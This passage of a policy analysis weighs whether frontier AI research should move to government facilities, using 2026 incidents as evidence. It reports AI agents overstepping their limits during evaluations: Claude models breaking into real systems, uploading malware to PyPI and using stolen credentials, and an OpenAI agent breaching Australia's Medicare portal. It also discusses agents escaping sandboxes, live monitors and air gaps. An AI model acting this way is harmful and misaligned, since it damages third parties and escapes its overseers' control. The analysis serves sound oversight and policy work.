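These rankings are Belfield's own judgments, which he presents as a contribution to an unsettled debate. The partnership ranks best on five of the seven properties but worst on feasibility, which should carry more weight than the others because the partnership has no benefits unless governments build it. The White House briefly tried to keep new models from British testers in September 2026, which was discouraging because a government that hesitates to let a close ally test a finished model is unlikely to give that ally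 a say over training.

### The argument for early detection

Supporters of moving the research can argue as follows:

1. Serious dangers can appear while a company is still training, testing or privately using a model.
2. Companies often notice these dangers late or are slow to report them.
3. People in a government facility would notice them earlier, or officials would hear of them sooner.
4. With earlier knowledge, someone could prevent harm.
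5. No lighter arrangement would work nearly as well.

Several incidents that came to light in the second half of 2026 help to test these claims.

### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI disclosed the July breakout on July 21. Two days later, Anthropic began searching records of its own hacking tests for anything similar. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases Anthropic had found by July 24. In August, the company found a fourth case, from the previous January, in records the first search had missed.

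In every case, Anthropic had asked a Claude model to find a hidden piece of information on a simulated network built by the same outside partner. The model was told it had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open.

- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. It realized in all four runs that the company was real, and carried on.
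- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, a public library of code. Fifteen real systems ran the software in about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's stolen credentials to get into its database.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's systems. It stopped when it realized that they were real.

Anthropic first described the cases as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. In September, it withdrew that assessment for the three cases it had studied in depth. It had rerun parts of the Mythos 5 test with clearer signs that the network was real, and the model still took offensive actions until the evidence was unmistakable. The company concluded that its models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. Its tests before release had not led it to expect misbehavior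 this serious.

### The Medicare breach

On June 19, 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get unpublished data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI told the government it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records.

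| Stage | Time taken |
| --- | --- |
| From the breach until OpenAI's security team had recorded it | Up to 54 days |
| From then until OpenAI emailed the agency responsible | At least 29 days |
| From the email until the prime minister's office heard | 9 days |

OpenAI found the breach by reviewing billions of old runs. It then sent its warning to an inbox for tips from the public, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI states that the access happened during internal training and evaluation, and apologizes for its response.

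### Would a government facility have done better?

These cases leave little doubt that danger can appear before release, and they show that companies can be slow to notice it. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation who said that OpenAI did not notice its agent's attack on Hugging Face until well after the threat was contained. Someone had already alerted the FBI by then, so if this account is right, part of the government knew about the danger before the developer did.

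Slow reporting is a separate problem. According to Nolan (2026), OpenAI did not confirm that its agents had taken over a German wiki until Reuters reported it, though unnamed employees said they had known for weeks. Anthropic was much quicker and began notifying its victims three days after finding the first cases. The Institute for Progress says neither California's law nor New York's would have required OpenAI to disclose the July breakout.

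The claim that a government facility would notice sooner has much less support. Britain's AI Security Institute took three days to notice what its own agents were doing in July, while Anthropic took months in some cases. But the Institute is only one example.

The table distinguishes a sealed facility, which has no outside connection, from one that is merely government-owned.

| Incident | Would a sealed facility have prevented it? | Would officials have heard sooner? | Could a government facility with internet access have suffered it? |
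| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's four cases | Yes | Only once someone searched the records | Yes, through the same mistake |
| Medicare breach | Yes, but the agent could not have used the live internet for its research | Probably, by about a month | Yes |
| Attack on Hugging Face | Yes, if the separation was physical | Unclear, since the FBI reportedly knew before OpenAI | Yes |
| German wiki | Yes | Probably, if staff on site knew | Yes |
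| British institute's tests | Yes, but the testers wanted the agents to download tools | Staff were already government employees | It did |

In every row, the air gap prevents the harm, whether a company or the government owns the building. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as it intended, and a company could isolate them without government help. A software barrier might not be enough, because OpenAI's models escaped theirs through a previously unknown flaw.

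An air gap can also make dangerous behavior harder to recognize. If Mythos 5 had uploaded its package to a sealed copy of PyPI, its claim to be in a simulation would have been true, and testers might have seen only a clever solution to the exercise. When Anthropic later recreated the situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. The newer models acted this way only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the results to the real world.

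A government facility would have removed some of the reporting delay. Officials on site could have learned of the Medicare breach when OpenAI's staff did, at least 29 days before the company's email. But officials at an American facility would have told the US government, which would still have had to tell the Australian government. The breach would also have been much more serious diplomatically, because an agent run by the US government would have broken into an allied government's computers. If the target had been Chinese, the Chinese government might have taken the breach for a deliberate attack.

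Earlier knowledge could have prevented harm. If Anthropic had discovered the January case at the time, it could have checked the other exercises from the same partner and closed the open connection before the later attacks. The German wiki incident closely resembled the sequence that led to the attack on Hugging Face, so a prompt report might have alerted security staff at OpenAI or another company. Anthropic's runs each lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, long enough for a live monitor to intervene.

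The hardest claim to defend is that the research must move to a government facility. Anthropic says its new live monitors reliably catch the behavior seen in its incidents. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian inquiry that after the Medicare breach the company added monitoring that lets staff stop training immediately if a model uses the internet improperly. Xinhua's *OpenAI imposes new precautions following breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that he also said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of such incidents. A reporting law and government evaluators inside the companies could provide most of the early warning without moving the research.

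The case for hosting particular experiments is stronger. Hammond wanted scientists to deliberately train models to behave badly, to learn how such models fail. He thought this was too risky for a private company. A sealed government facility would suit that work, and it would not need to outspend the industry or take over anyone's most capable model.

### Automated AI research

The incidents of 2026 involved models that people were training or testing. If AI systems take over the research, they may produce a more capable model before anyone outside the company has examined the previous one. The July letter from company employees asked the government to support international tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

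The letter hardly explained its reasoning, which the Institute for Progress examined. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that AI research could be fully automated by 2028. The length of software tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take people, has been doubling about every seven months. In one open-ended safety project, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97 percent, while two human researchers with a similar amount of time improved it by 23 percent. In a simple forecast, METR projects that AI will do more than 99 percent of AI research tasks by 2032.

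None of these figures shows how much faster AI would improve. Automation might only maintain the present rate of progress, or researchers might run short of useful data. Models may also keep getting better at mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, without improving as much at work that is harder to judge.

But waiting for certainty would be risky because governments build institutions slowly. If the seven-month doubling trend continued, the tasks AI could complete would become about six times longer during the 18 months it usually takes to set up an FFRDC. That is a reason to prepare now, but it is also a reason against any plan that depends on a new laboratory.

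The institute proposes agreeing in advance on the level at which automated research would become too dangerous, but it does not recommend moving all frontier research into government facilities. A company that reached that level would have incentives to shift computers and staff toward safety research or useful applications. The institute also wants CAISI to have at least $84 million a year, more than eight times its current budget, and to place staff inside the companies.

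Having CAISI inspect company laboratories is a better place to start than a national project, because those laboratories already exist. Inspections would be too weak if a company's systems improved substantially between them. The government would then need a way to stop the work quickly, and controlling the building and computers would be one of the surest.

### Slower work and lost staff

Belfield expects strict security to make hiring harder and slow the research. Staff might have to leave their phones outside, work in cramped rooms without windows and give up ordinary messaging software. To get a clearance, they might have to disclose their finances, drug use and sexual preferences, and ask permission to travel. Some facilities admit only citizens. A new project would also have to wait for the next generation of chips, because companies would already have ordered the current one.

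Hammond's arrangement would let researchers keep their company salaries, which would solve one problem of government hiring. Foreign researchers would still need clearances, and some people might still refuse to accept the restrictions. Automation might reduce the number of people the project needed, but then it would matter more whether the few who remained could recognize a danger and were willing to stop the work.

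Supporters can reply that companies need much better security anyway. In 2024, Belfield reported that no company met the third of five levels on a widely used scale, so none could be expected to stop criminal gangs or a malicious employee, let alone a hostile state. Slower work may also be welcome if research is moving too fast for anyone to check it. But this works only if every leading developer faces the same rules, because if joining is voluntary, the careful companies will fall behind the others.

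### Secrecy and outside critics

Anthropic changed its explanation of its incidents within two months. It published the full record of the Mythos 5 attack, so anyone can dispute the new explanation too. It also gave METR wide access for an independent investigation and allowed employees to share confidential information with it. Officials at a classified facility might have kept the record secret, and the first explanation could have lasted much longer, as Lewis Strauss's story about the wind did after Castle Bravo.

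Hastings-Woodhouse tries to replace outside critics with protected ones inside the project. Staff could challenge a decision anonymously through a representative. A special inspector general could examine the project's safety practices, and a separate team could estimate the risk of catastrophe at each checkpoint. These are good safeguards against managers who ignore a warning, but they are less useful against an error shared by everyone with a clearance. Belfield notes that secrecy helped cause false alarms during the Cold War, including the American belief in a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union.

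A project could keep its weights secret and still publish much of its safety research. Hastings-Woodhouse would put research on verifying international agreements outside the secure core, perhaps at Sandia, so that people with lower clearances could take part and foreign scientists could collaborate.

### A race with China

A single project would end the race among American companies. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that Anthropic's safety policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a less careful competitor got ahead. A single project could hold everyone to the same limits.

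A government project could make the race with China worse. Belfield argues that a country with no hope of catching up would have to accept American dominance, negotiate or make threats. A project run by one government would look especially threatening because its leader could secretly decide to use the AI for a surprise attack. Such a plan would be harder to keep secret in a partnership of several allies and companies, which could also show rivals edited safety results to reassure them.

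This favors a project shared with allies over a purely national one, but it doesn't show that either is safer than the current arrangement. Several companies competing in public may alarm the Chinese government less than a single project that the US government calls a race to superintelligence. Concentrating the work would also let one spy steal more of it, as Klaus Fuchs did at Los Alamos.

A pause at an American facility would not stop work in China. Supporters of the project therefore need either an agreement that both countries can verify or a lead long enough to allow a pause. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the government to start developing ways to verify such an agreement when the project begins. If it waited until a dangerous model appeared, it might have to choose between continuing and trusting China to pause too.

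### A state that alone controls powerful AI

Leaving AI with companies also concentrates power. The Institute for Progress warns that a company that automates its research could keep for itself models far more capable than any the public can use, and gain large advantages in business, hacking or persuasion. A government at least answers to voters and courts, but it has an army and police, and could use advanced AI to weaken the people who are supposed to restrain it.

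The national project's safeguards address only part of this problem. Its board would decide whether a model was technically safe, but others would decide how to use it strategically. The board could block a model that might escape, but it could not stop a president from using an obedient model against political opponents. Hastings-Woodhouse says that the concentration of power deserves serious attention but does not address it in her paper.

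Automation would weaken another check on the government. The Manhattan Project needed thousands of people, and some of its scientists openly opposed using the bomb against Japan. They failed, but a government that depends on its scientists has some reason to listen to them. If AI systems did most of the work, there would be very few people who could refuse to do it.

Allies could provide some restraint in Belfield's partnership because they would contribute money, expertise and chips. They would have the most influence before training was complete. Afterward, the United States would have the weights on its own soil, and an ally that left the partnership could not take them away.

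Ball proposes that the government authorize several private organizations to certify AI companies, so that no single body is in charge. Companies would choose whether to seek certification, and those certified would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. This would keep AI development spread across several companies and let different kinds of oversight compete, but a reckless company could opt out.

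The American government's conduct in 2026 is a reason for caution about a single government-controlled project. When officials told CAISI to pause its public reports, companies and other laboratories could still test models and publish their findings. Those companies and laboratories would have had no comparable model to test if the government had controlled the only frontier project. Hosting a few dangerous experiments in government facilities would carry much less of this risk, because companies would keep their own models and outside scientists could keep studying them.

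## What the cases show about the capacities a government laboratory needs

Even a laboratory that hosted only a few dangerous experiments would need skilled staff, computers, a secure building and officials willing to act on its findings. The table compares the bodies described so far. The second column gives each body's degree of involvement, from setting test methods (1) to doing the research (5), or the nearest equivalent.

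| Body | Degree | Legal power over others | When it sees the work | Independent of promotion? | Security | Finds risks early? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Atomic Energy Commission | 5 | Could forbid private work | From the start | No | Strict, after spies had taken the bomb design | Reactor cooling faults, yes; Castle Bravo's fallout, no |
| NIH (recombinant DNA) | 1, plus its own experiment | Could withhold grants | Before funded work began | No | Used its strictest containment | Tested a feared danger and found it small |
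| Select agent program and grant reviews | 3 | Can suspend laboratories and withhold grants | Before funding, then at inspections | Partly | A registered laboratory shipped live anthrax | Not in the accidents of 2014 and 2015 |
| Energy Department laboratories | 2 | None | Before or after release | No | Classified sites, with less protected research computers | Not public |
| CAISI | 1 and 2 | None | Before release | Partly | Tests American models through cloud services | Yes, flaws in safeguards |
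| NSA | 2 | None under the June order, but officials can use export controls | Up to 30 days before trusted partners | Partly | Classified sites | No public case |
| UK AI Security Institute | 2 | None | Usually late in development | Mostly | Agents reached real targets during a test | Yes, flaws in safeguards |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | 5 | None | From the start, for its own models | No | Publishes many of its weights | Early warnings only |

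In these eight cases, greater legal power did not consistently lead to earlier discovery of problems. The Atomic Energy Commission could stop almost anyone's nuclear work but still misjudged the fallout from Castle Bravo, while British testers with no legal power found flaws that companies had missed. The cases differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of legal power, which is still useful because testers who depend on consent can examine only the companies that cooperate.

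### Access to models and to employees

A laboratory with access to a model may still find little. According to Transformer, OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have reported some privately, but the gap suggests that it needs more testers as well as more models to test.

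The Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel that investigated serious hacking incidents, also provides some evidence of what happens when companies stop cooperating. It completed only three major investigations after 2021. While it was examining Chinese intrusions into American telephone networks, companies became reluctant to share information, and the board could not compel them to. The Trump administration dismissed its members in early 2025. CNAS proposes an equivalent board for AI with full-time members and subpoena power, as well as legal protection for companies that disclose information. It also wants the government to plan for compulsory testing in case the voluntary agreements fail.

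A laboratory can learn a good deal without testing a model. Wasil and colleagues recommend that officials regularly interview employees of AI companies, and that a hotline for reports be staffed by people trained to recognize an AI emergency. These measures would have suited the German wiki incident, because OpenAI employees said they had known about it for weeks. They would also cost much less than a testing program.

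### Expertise and pay

CAISI has six small teams, working on cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, the security of agents, general abilities, real-world use and partnerships. At the end of September 2026, none of them was hiring, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISI*. Employees must be American citizens, which excludes many of the AI researchers who work in the United States.

Lack of money is probably the main obstacle. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for CAISI in the 2026 fiscal year. Transformer puts the total at about $15 million by adding half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, but borrowers usually have to repay the fund within five years. CNAS estimates that an employee costs $342,000 a year, which is a $190,000 salary plus 30 percent of that for benefits and 50 percent for overhead. At that rate, $10 million would pay for 29 people if CAISI spent nothing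 on computing. There is no official headcount, but Transformer reports that the British institute has more than three times CAISI's staff, which suggests that CAISI has a few dozen people.

The proposed increases vary widely. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes a bill that would establish CAISI in law and authorize $20 million a year through 2032. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously in June. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the amount insufficient, but he withdrew an amendment for $100 million and another to remove the bill's cap on the number of technical experts CAISI could hire. The administration has asked for $28 million for 2027, according to NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026). CNAS proposes $59.2 million, enough for 100 employees, including ten specialists in cyberattacks and ten in biology.

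More money would not close the gap with company pay. CNAS's assumed salary of $190,000 is just below the maximum on the main federal pay scale in 2025. If the Federation of American Scientists used about the same cap in its comparison, its figures imply that a new PhD at an AI company often receives about $380,000 a year and a senior researcher at least $950,000. Some researchers also own shares in private AI companies, which makes it harder for the government to employ them.

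Britain's experience suggests that a government can build a good team despite limits on pay. The top salary advertised by Britain's AI Security Institute, £145,000, is roughly the same as the American ceiling at recent exchange rates, although salaries are generally lower in London than in San Francisco. But the institute had several times the budget of its American counterpart and permission to hire quickly. It also pays for outside expertise, and has awarded more than £27 million to over 60 research teams through its Alignment Project.

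### Computing and secure facilities

Testing a model takes much less computing than training one. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, which proposes an enlarged center called CAISI+, cites an estimate that 128 to 512 of the most advanced chips would be enough for testing. Meta used 16,000 chips to train its Llama 3.1 model, and xAI's Colossus cluster has had 200,000. CNAS allows $5 million a year for computing at CAISI.

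These estimates may be too low for testing agents. A model can answer an exam question in seconds, but an agent may work on one simulated attack for hours, and testers need to repeat the attack many times. The British institute has warned that tests that use little computing power can understate the danger. Buying more computing time from a cloud company would help, but the laboratory would then depend on the industry it was judging. CNAS reported in 2025 that private companies owned almost 94 percent of the computing power in the United States.

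A laboratory needs a model's weights for some tests, such as examining the model's internal workings for signs of deception. Holding weights makes the laboratory a target for foreign spies, so the CAISI+ proposal calls for a disconnected facility at the highest of five security levels defined by the research organization RAND. It cites consultants who found that no existing data center or AI laboratory could keep out a determined state, so the government would have to do new security research before it could finish the building. The proposal concludes that without such a facility, CAISI+ could not safely hold the weights and could do much less.

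Security also has to keep agents from getting out, which the British institute failed to do in July. CAISI has since published guidance on preparing for incidents during training and testing, according to NIST's publication list. A laboratory would need to follow this guidance itself and have someone watch the agents while they run.

### Speed

CAISI took a month to produce its full report on GLM-5.2 but only a week for its narrower one on Kimi K3. The better approach depends on the decision officials have to make. A quick test can show that a model is unusually good at hacking, in time for hospitals and banks to patch their systems. It is much less useful for determining whether the model would deceive the people supervising it.

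The slowest step in classified testing may be getting security clearances for the people who write or mark the tests, which commonly takes months. Some staff at the proposed National AI Laboratory would also need clearances, but the proposal does not estimate the delay. A government that waits for an alarming model before it recruits testers will therefore get its first classified results long after the model is in use. It could avoid some of this delay by keeping a reserve of cleared specialists at the national laboratories and existing research centers, whom CAISI could borrow.

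### Independence

The White House was involved in running CAISI well before October, when it was planning to take over three of the center's officials. About six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited the White House's science and cyber chiefs to help manage the center, according to a report summarized by Reuters.

Transformer reports that members of the House Science Committee have discussed moving CAISI to the Energy, Defense or State Department because the Commerce Department's main job is to promote economic growth. Energy would bring supercomputers and nuclear expertise, and Defense would bring knowledge of military uses. But either move would replace one conflict of interest with another, because Energy relies on AI companies for the Genesis Mission and Defense wants to use their most capable models.

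A legal duty to publish would probably do more good. NIH also had a conflict of interest over recombinant DNA, but critics could check its work because it published even results that were awkward for it. Senator Budd (2026) wrote to the White House that open findings from CAISI benefit outside researchers and help businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models, and that CAISI could publish while working alongside the NSA. Some results would have to stay secret, but a law could require a public summary within a fixed time and a written reason for anything left out.

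### From a finding to a decision

In June 2026, the government took two Anthropic models offline, apparently soon after CAISI had tested at least one of them. CAISI had access, skilled testers and a result in time, but Transformer reports that its tests had little influence on the decision. The decision came out of a struggle among people the president listens to, including his chief of staff, the Treasury secretary, a former AI adviser and several business leaders.

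Earlier warnings about Castle Bravo's fallout and the Fermi 1 reactor met the same fate.

Under the CAISI+ proposal, the law would make the center's director the principal adviser to the president and the National Security Council on AI risks. The director could put warnings into the president's daily intelligence briefing and call emergency meetings of senior security officials. These powers would make a warning hard to miss, but officials could still ignore it.

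Wasil and colleagues suggest agreeing on the response beforehand. Agencies would write plans for particular emergencies, decide what evidence would trigger each plan, assign responsibilities, and hold regular drills. For example, officials might agree that if a model completed a realistic network attack in most of its attempts, the developer would delay its release until operators of power grids and hospitals had strengthened their defenses. A trigger like this could be badly chosen, but officials who wanted to disregard it would have to explain why, and the developer would know what to expect.

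### Two designs for a larger laboratory

The Federation of American Scientists has published two main designs for filling these gaps. CAISI+ would expand the existing center inside the government. The National AI Laboratory would be a new FFRDC, run by a contractor for the Commerce Department.

| | CAISI+ | National AI Laboratory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Annual cost | $67–155 million | A few tens of millions for a prototype, or about $130 million at full size |
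| Set-up cost | $155–275 million | Not estimated |
| Staff | 80–150 technical staff | Dozens, or about 700, judging by a comparable center |
| Employer | The government, using special hiring and pay rules | The contractor |
| Computing | Its own secure cluster, plus time at the national laboratories | Bought or rented, with no security level specified |
| Power to demand models | None at first | None |
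| Route to a decision | Directly to the president | Through the Commerce Department |
| Time to set up | More than 18 months | About 18 months |

Over its proposed first five years, CAISI+ would cost between $490 million and about $1.05 billion if it paid for full operations throughout. It would mainly add a secure place to examine model weights and a direct line to the president, and it would also fund research on keeping AI systems under control. But the proposal would only ask the White House to study whether the center needs legal powers, such as the right to demand models or incident reports, so in the center's first years a company could still refuse to show it anything.

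The proposed center's budget is generous for its size, at roughly $840,000 to $1 million per technical employee, but much of that would go to computing and security. Federal pay limits would prevent it from using the rest to match company salaries, even with the higher pay scales and retention bonuses that the proposal recommends.

The National AI Laboratory has the opposite problem. Its contractor could pay market salaries, but its budget might be too small to cover them. The proposal bases the laboratory's full-size figures on Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and $130 million a year. That is $186,000 per person for all expenses, less than the salary alone in CNAS's plan. If the laboratory paid everyone a salary of $380,000, plus CNAS's allowance for benefits and overhead, it could afford about 190 people before buying any computers.

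A smaller, better-paid laboratory might still be worth the money. Its researchers could publish and study basic questions that companies neglect. According to the proposal, some leading industry researchers have accepted much lower pay at universities for that freedom. The laboratory could also start with the prototype. But the Commerce Department would need CAISI's experts to supervise it. Past sponsors have also struggled to get the degree of supervision right. The Energy Department tightened its oversight of its laboratories after complaints about how it managed them, then faced complaints of micromanagement.

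The most serious weakness is that the laboratory would both look for security risks and help the Commerce Department promote exports of American AI. This would recreate part of the conflict that led Congress to break up the Atomic Energy Commission. Congress could easily fix this by giving the export work to someone else.

The two proposals are compatible, and the laboratory proposal also recommends strengthening CAISI. Strengthening CAISI should come first, since it already has agreements with companies and would have to oversee any new contractor. The CAISI+ plan aimed for full capacity by early 2027, but Congress has not provided the money. If the plan's 18-month schedule began in January 2027, CAISI would not reach full capacity before the middle of 2028.

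### How many reviews could a laboratory handle?

Google released four models in seven weeks in the fall of 2026, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis. If each was a covered frontier model and the government used the full 30 days it may have under the June order, the four reviews would take 120 days of work in those 49 days. On average, more than two reviews would be going on at any time, so the government would need at least three teams for Google alone.

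For six companies releasing models at the same pace, the calculation is:

6 companies × 4 models × 30 days ÷ 49 days = 14.7 teams

The government would need 15 teams if the releases were spread evenly. If all six companies released models on the same days, each would at times have three models under review, and the government would need 18 teams. Fifteen teams of eight would employ 120 testers, which is more than the technical staff of the smaller version of CAISI+ and four-fifths of the technical staff of the larger version.

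The answer depends mainly on how many releases need a review and how long each review takes:

| Assumption | Models reviewed in 49 days | Days per review | Teams needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every release gets a full review | 24 | 30 | 15 |
| One release in four gets a full review | 6 | 30 | 4 |
| Every release gets a one-week review | 24 | 7 | 4 |
| One release in four gets a one-week review | 6 | 7 | 1 |

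The calculation could be too high, since six companies may not keep up Google's pace and one team could handle several models if computers ran most of the tests. But it leaves out models that companies use internally and never release, and several of the dangers of 2026 appeared in those models.

The second row is the most sensible target. A laboratory could run quick automated tests on every release and save its full reviews for models that did much better than their predecessors or behaved strangely. It would sometimes miss a dangerous model that looked ordinary in the quick tests. But giving every model only a week would make it more likely to miss dangers in the most capable models, which can do the most harm.

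### Limits of the comparison

AI differs from nuclear and biological research in ways that weaken any lesson from them. A model can be in many places at once, so nobody can be sure of recovering every copy of a stolen file, whereas the Atomic Energy Commission could demand its uranium back. Registering the organizations that hold a dangerous model would therefore protect the public less than registering those that hold anthrax, particularly once the model's weights were public.

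Because AI models can be copied, testers can also repeat an accident with one detail changed, as Anthropic did with part of the Mythos 5 attack. A laboratory with the model's weights could do this hundreds of times. Nobody could repeat the Castle Bravo explosion this way, and the laboratory might learn more from one accident than the Atomic Energy Commission or CDC could.

AI also changes within weeks, so a report on one model may be out of date before officials finish discussing it. The laboratory's staff, test methods and computers stay useful for longer than its findings, so it needs a steady budget more than money for any single study.

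Finally, private companies lead the field, and their staff will probably keep finding many of the dangers first. A government laboratory can still check what they report, use classified information they aren't allowed to see, and study risks that companies have little reason to look for.
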